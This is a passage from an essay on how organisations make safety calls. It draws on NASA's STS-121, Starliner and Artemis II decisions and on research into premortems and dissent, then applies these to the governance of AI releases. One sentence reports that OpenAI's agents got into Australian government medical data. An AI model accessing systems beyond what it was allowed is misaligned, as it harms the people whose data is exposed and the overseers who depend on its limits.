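Developers could still borrow the trials' way of handling repeated tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company makes a small, useless fix after each failure and tests again, the model has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A company can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how many attempts it will allow, or by demanding a better score on each retest. It can also say what result would keep a pause in place, which OpenAI did not do before it restarted training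 in October 2026.

### A launch over two recorded objections

When no exact rule is available, someone has to judge. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended a technical authority that did not depend on the shuttle programme for money or orders. NASA gave its engineering and safety officials their own reporting line to the agency's leadership, and set up a separate engineering centre to check programmes' work.

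The first serious test was the shuttle Discovery's flight STS-121 in 2006. Foam from the fuel tank had destroyed Columbia, and engineers were worried about 37 small pieces of foam called ice-frost ramps, which covered brackets on the tank. The heaviest fragment known to have broken off a ramp in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds. In computer models, pieces of 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, do catastrophic damage. NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning such damage was likely over about 100 flights.

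About 20 senior officials voted at the STS-121 flight readiness review, according to Kestenbaum (2006). Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted "no-go". They had some support at lower levels. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group that considered the risk unacceptable. NASA administrator Michael Griffin approved the launch anyway.

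Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) gives Griffin's reasons at length. He thought the rating was wrong, because the shuttle had made 113 flights with these ramps and had never been lost because of them. He also argued that foam could not endanger the crew during the ascent. In his view, new cameras and sensors would reveal any damage, and the astronauts could then repair it or wait on the space station for another shuttle. If NASA waited for a better design, he said, it would have to rush the remaining station flights before the shuttle retired in 2010.

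The first argument was weak. Even if the ramps had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, there would be a 32% chance of 113 flights without such a loss. NASA had also removed some other foam from the tank since the last flight, although wind-tunnel tests suggested this would not make the ramps more dangerous.

The argument about the crew was much stronger because it held even if the engineers' rating was right. O'Connor and Scolese accepted it. On the flight certificate, both men crossed out the words saying they concurred and wrote that they remained "no-go" because NASA might lose the shuttle (Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, 2006). They added that they would not appeal. O'Connor said he had wanted the administrator to decide because the risk was too great for the shuttle programme to accept by itself (Harwood's *Officials tell reporters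 about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, 2006).

Griffin overruled the warning without discounting it. He heard the objection in full, answered it in public, and had a second shuttle being prepared in case a rescue was needed. He also said he would try to end the shuttle programme if it lost another vehicle. The officials who approved the Challenger launch, by contrast, never learned that engineers had objected.

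The fallback was flawed because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. If the chance of serious damage was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of damage on both would have been 1 in 10,000. But if foam had crippled Discovery, everyone would have had good reason to think the true chance per flight was much higher. O'Connor agreed that launching the rescue would have been a hard decision.

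Waiting would not have helped quickly either, because engineers had already tried a new ramp design and it did worse than the old one in the wind tunnel. Two senior officials' votes against launching had not kept Discovery on the ground, but the weather rules did on July 1 and 2. It launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, as it probably would have whether Griffin or the engineers were right about the ramps.

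### Starliner comes home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station for a planned stay of about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move towards the station. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

Ground tests showed that a Teflon seal could swell in the heat and block the flow of propellant, but engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters could withstand on the way home. Boeing was confident that the crew could return in Starliner. On August 24, NASA decided to bring it back empty. The bodies that NASA polled included the independent engineering, safety and medical authorities (SpacePolicyOnline.com, 2024). They all favoured an empty return, but two of the officials in charge told SpaceNews that the decision had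 been very close.

Because the astronauts could come home in a Crew Dragon, a type of spacecraft that had already carried several crews, NASA did not need proof that Starliner would fail. The thrusters' unexplained behaviour was enough reason not to use it for the return, even though waiting kept the astronauts in orbit for more than eight months and two other astronauts lost their seats.

Starliner landed safely in September. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, found it hard to watch a successful landing without the crew, but still thought the decision was right (The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, 2024). One thruster on the crew capsule had failed during the return, and officials pointed out at the time that a spare had taken over. But according to the investigation NASA published in February 2026, the capsule had only one working thruster left for that direction of control,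 and losing it would have killed anyone aboard (The Space Review's *We failed them*, 2026).

This gives NASA's decision only limited support. The thruster that failed had a different design from the ones the engineers were worried about, so its failure neither confirmed nor refuted their specific concern. But it does mean that the landing was a near miss, which nobody could have learned just from seeing the capsule land intact.

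The investigation also shows that a cautious decision can come from a bad process. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, had spoken in 2024 of "combating organizational silence", and Stich had described the meetings as tense but not heated. Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed, however, remembered yelling. One had stopped speaking up because managers would dismiss the point anyway, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol had been in the same position as NASA in 1986, and NASA's independent authorities did not stop it from happening again.

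Those authorities had not kept the crew off Starliner in the first place, either. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without solving the underlying heat problem. NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. It does not expect to fly another crew on Starliner before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

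### Artemis II and its heat shield

In 2022 NASA sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I. It came back with pieces of charred material missing from its heat shield. NASA found that the material was not porous enough to let gas escape, so gas had built up inside and cracked it. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and dipped again, which kept the shield too long in the temperature range that caused the damage.

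The capsule for the next flight, which would carry four astronauts, had nearly the same heat shield. NASA kept the shield and chose a shorter path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called this "playing Russian roulette" (Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*). Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on an independent review of the damage, called the shield "deviant" in an interview carried by KEYT, but thought NASA had the problem under control.

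In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, had the agency's experts present their evidence to both men. He announced at the start that he accepted the plan to fly (Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*), so the meeting could explain the decision but was unlikely to change it. Camarda left unconvinced, though the meeting did expose NASA's reasoning to a hostile expert. The engineers had also studied what would happen if large pieces of the heat shield came off entirely, and concluded that the structure underneath would hold. This was the closest thing to a fallback, since nobody could rescue the crew during re-entry.

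Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and splashed down on April 10. NASA later counted nine places where its heat shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The count is much better evidence for NASA's explanation of the cracking than the crew's survival is. NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and before the flight Orion's programme manager told National Geographic, for *Artemis II's last test*, that some damage would remain. The count closely matches that prediction, so the explanation is probably right.

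But we cannot tell from the flight how small the danger was. Artemis I also came back in one piece, with more than ten times the damage. After one safe flight, someone who had thought a 5% and a 0.5% chance of losing the crew equally likely should favour the lower figure by only 51% to 49%. Camarda also complained that NASA could have fixed the shield years earlier, and a safe return does not refute that. NASA has made the shield for Artemis III more porous.

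### Premortems

Independent officials can object only to problems that somebody has noticed. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to find unnoticed problems. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed, and everyone privately writes down why. The beetle programme's director might say that it is next summer and the bean crop is gone. A technician who would not accuse the director of recklessness may be willing to explain an imagined failure.

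Klein based the idea on *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain past and future events, some certain and others merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference.

This experiment counted and classified the reasons people gave for an outcome, but did not measure whether those reasons were correct. A longer list may just contain more mistakes. Advocates still often quote the experiment as proof that a premortem makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

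In a later test, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to judge a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its weaknesses. Losing confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but it would be a mistake if the plan was good. The study could not show whether the students' judgements had become more accurate.

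A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so even a small benefit justifies it. Barkett and colleagues recommend one before each AI release. The main danger is that a company will hold one, file the list of risks and treat them as dealt with.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its plan. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this role with sincere disagreement in small groups discussing a legal case. In some groups, one member really held a minority view, and in others, a member argued the same view because the experimenters had assigned the role. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate.

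Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. The groups chose between two options and could then ask for articles on either side. Groups whose members all agreed from the start asked mostly for articles that supported their choice. A member who really disagreed reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

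One likely reason is that everybody knows a devil's advocate will stop objecting when the exercise is over, so the group doesn't have to persuade them as it would a sincere dissenter, who will keep objecting. Having an advocate may also reassure the group that it has heard the other side.

Other studies have found that groups with a devil's advocate make better recommendations than groups that simply seek consensus, so neither experiment shows that the role is useless. But an organisation that already has a sincere dissenter, such as Boisjoly or Camarda, should listen to that person before it appoints someone to argue the opposing side. If everyone on the team agrees, it can look for someone outside the team who doesn't. Sincere dissenters can be wrong, and choosing people because they disagree would fill meetings with people who object to everything.

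### Whether executives should be able to overrule their safety staff

OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers want the company to remove that power. The reviewers also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Barkett and colleagues likewise want safety staff to be able to delay or stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They would also require the company to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it upwards by a separate route.

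NASA's experience supports requiring written answers more clearly than it supports granting a veto. O'Connor and Scolese could not stop Discovery's launch, but their votes forced the administrator to explain his decision and to say what would happen if they were right. A safety chief with a veto would take much more blame for a disaster than for a needless delay, and so might stop too many launches.

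However, Griffin had no financial stake in the shuttle. An executive at an AI company may gain a great deal from a release and bear only a small part of any harm, which is a good reason to trust that executive's override less. A company could keep the override but require the board to approve each use and publish the objection with the executive's reply. An executive with a good reply would lose little under this rule.

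### Whether a company should decide at all

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the journalist Jasper Jackson praised the decision but objected to who had made it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) argues that a company has strong financial reasons to have the best model on sale, and that even if OpenAI resists them, a competitor that is further behind may not. The public therefore depends on the good intentions of several companies. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He adds that OpenAI has been slow to admit its failures, and seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data.

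The argument is sound about incentives, because a decision-maker outside the company doesn't necessarily share its reasons for setting the stopping threshold too high. But a government has incentives of its own, such as winning a race with China, and it usually knows less about the model than the company does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

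An American company that pauses by itself can lose ground to its rivals, which is one of the main reasons not to stop alone. A compulsory wait would remove that disadvantage against other American companies, but not against any Chinese company that did not wait. The 90 days would help only if somebody used them to test the model and could act on the result.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, since few small companies train them.

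Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues report that before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers. They recommend AI evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access and who publish their findings.

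Outside review would also produce false alarms. Like the ministry's strict rule on beetle eggs, a good regulator might be wrong most of the times it stopped a release, and companies' complaints about this would be accurate.

Finding qualified people may be the hardest part. Barkett and his co-authors point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed about 11 weeks to examine a single question there. A regulator that had to judge every important training run would need many such teams, and would have to hire people from the companies or compete with the companies for staff.

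The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, and will have them in place a month before the standards they should check against are due.
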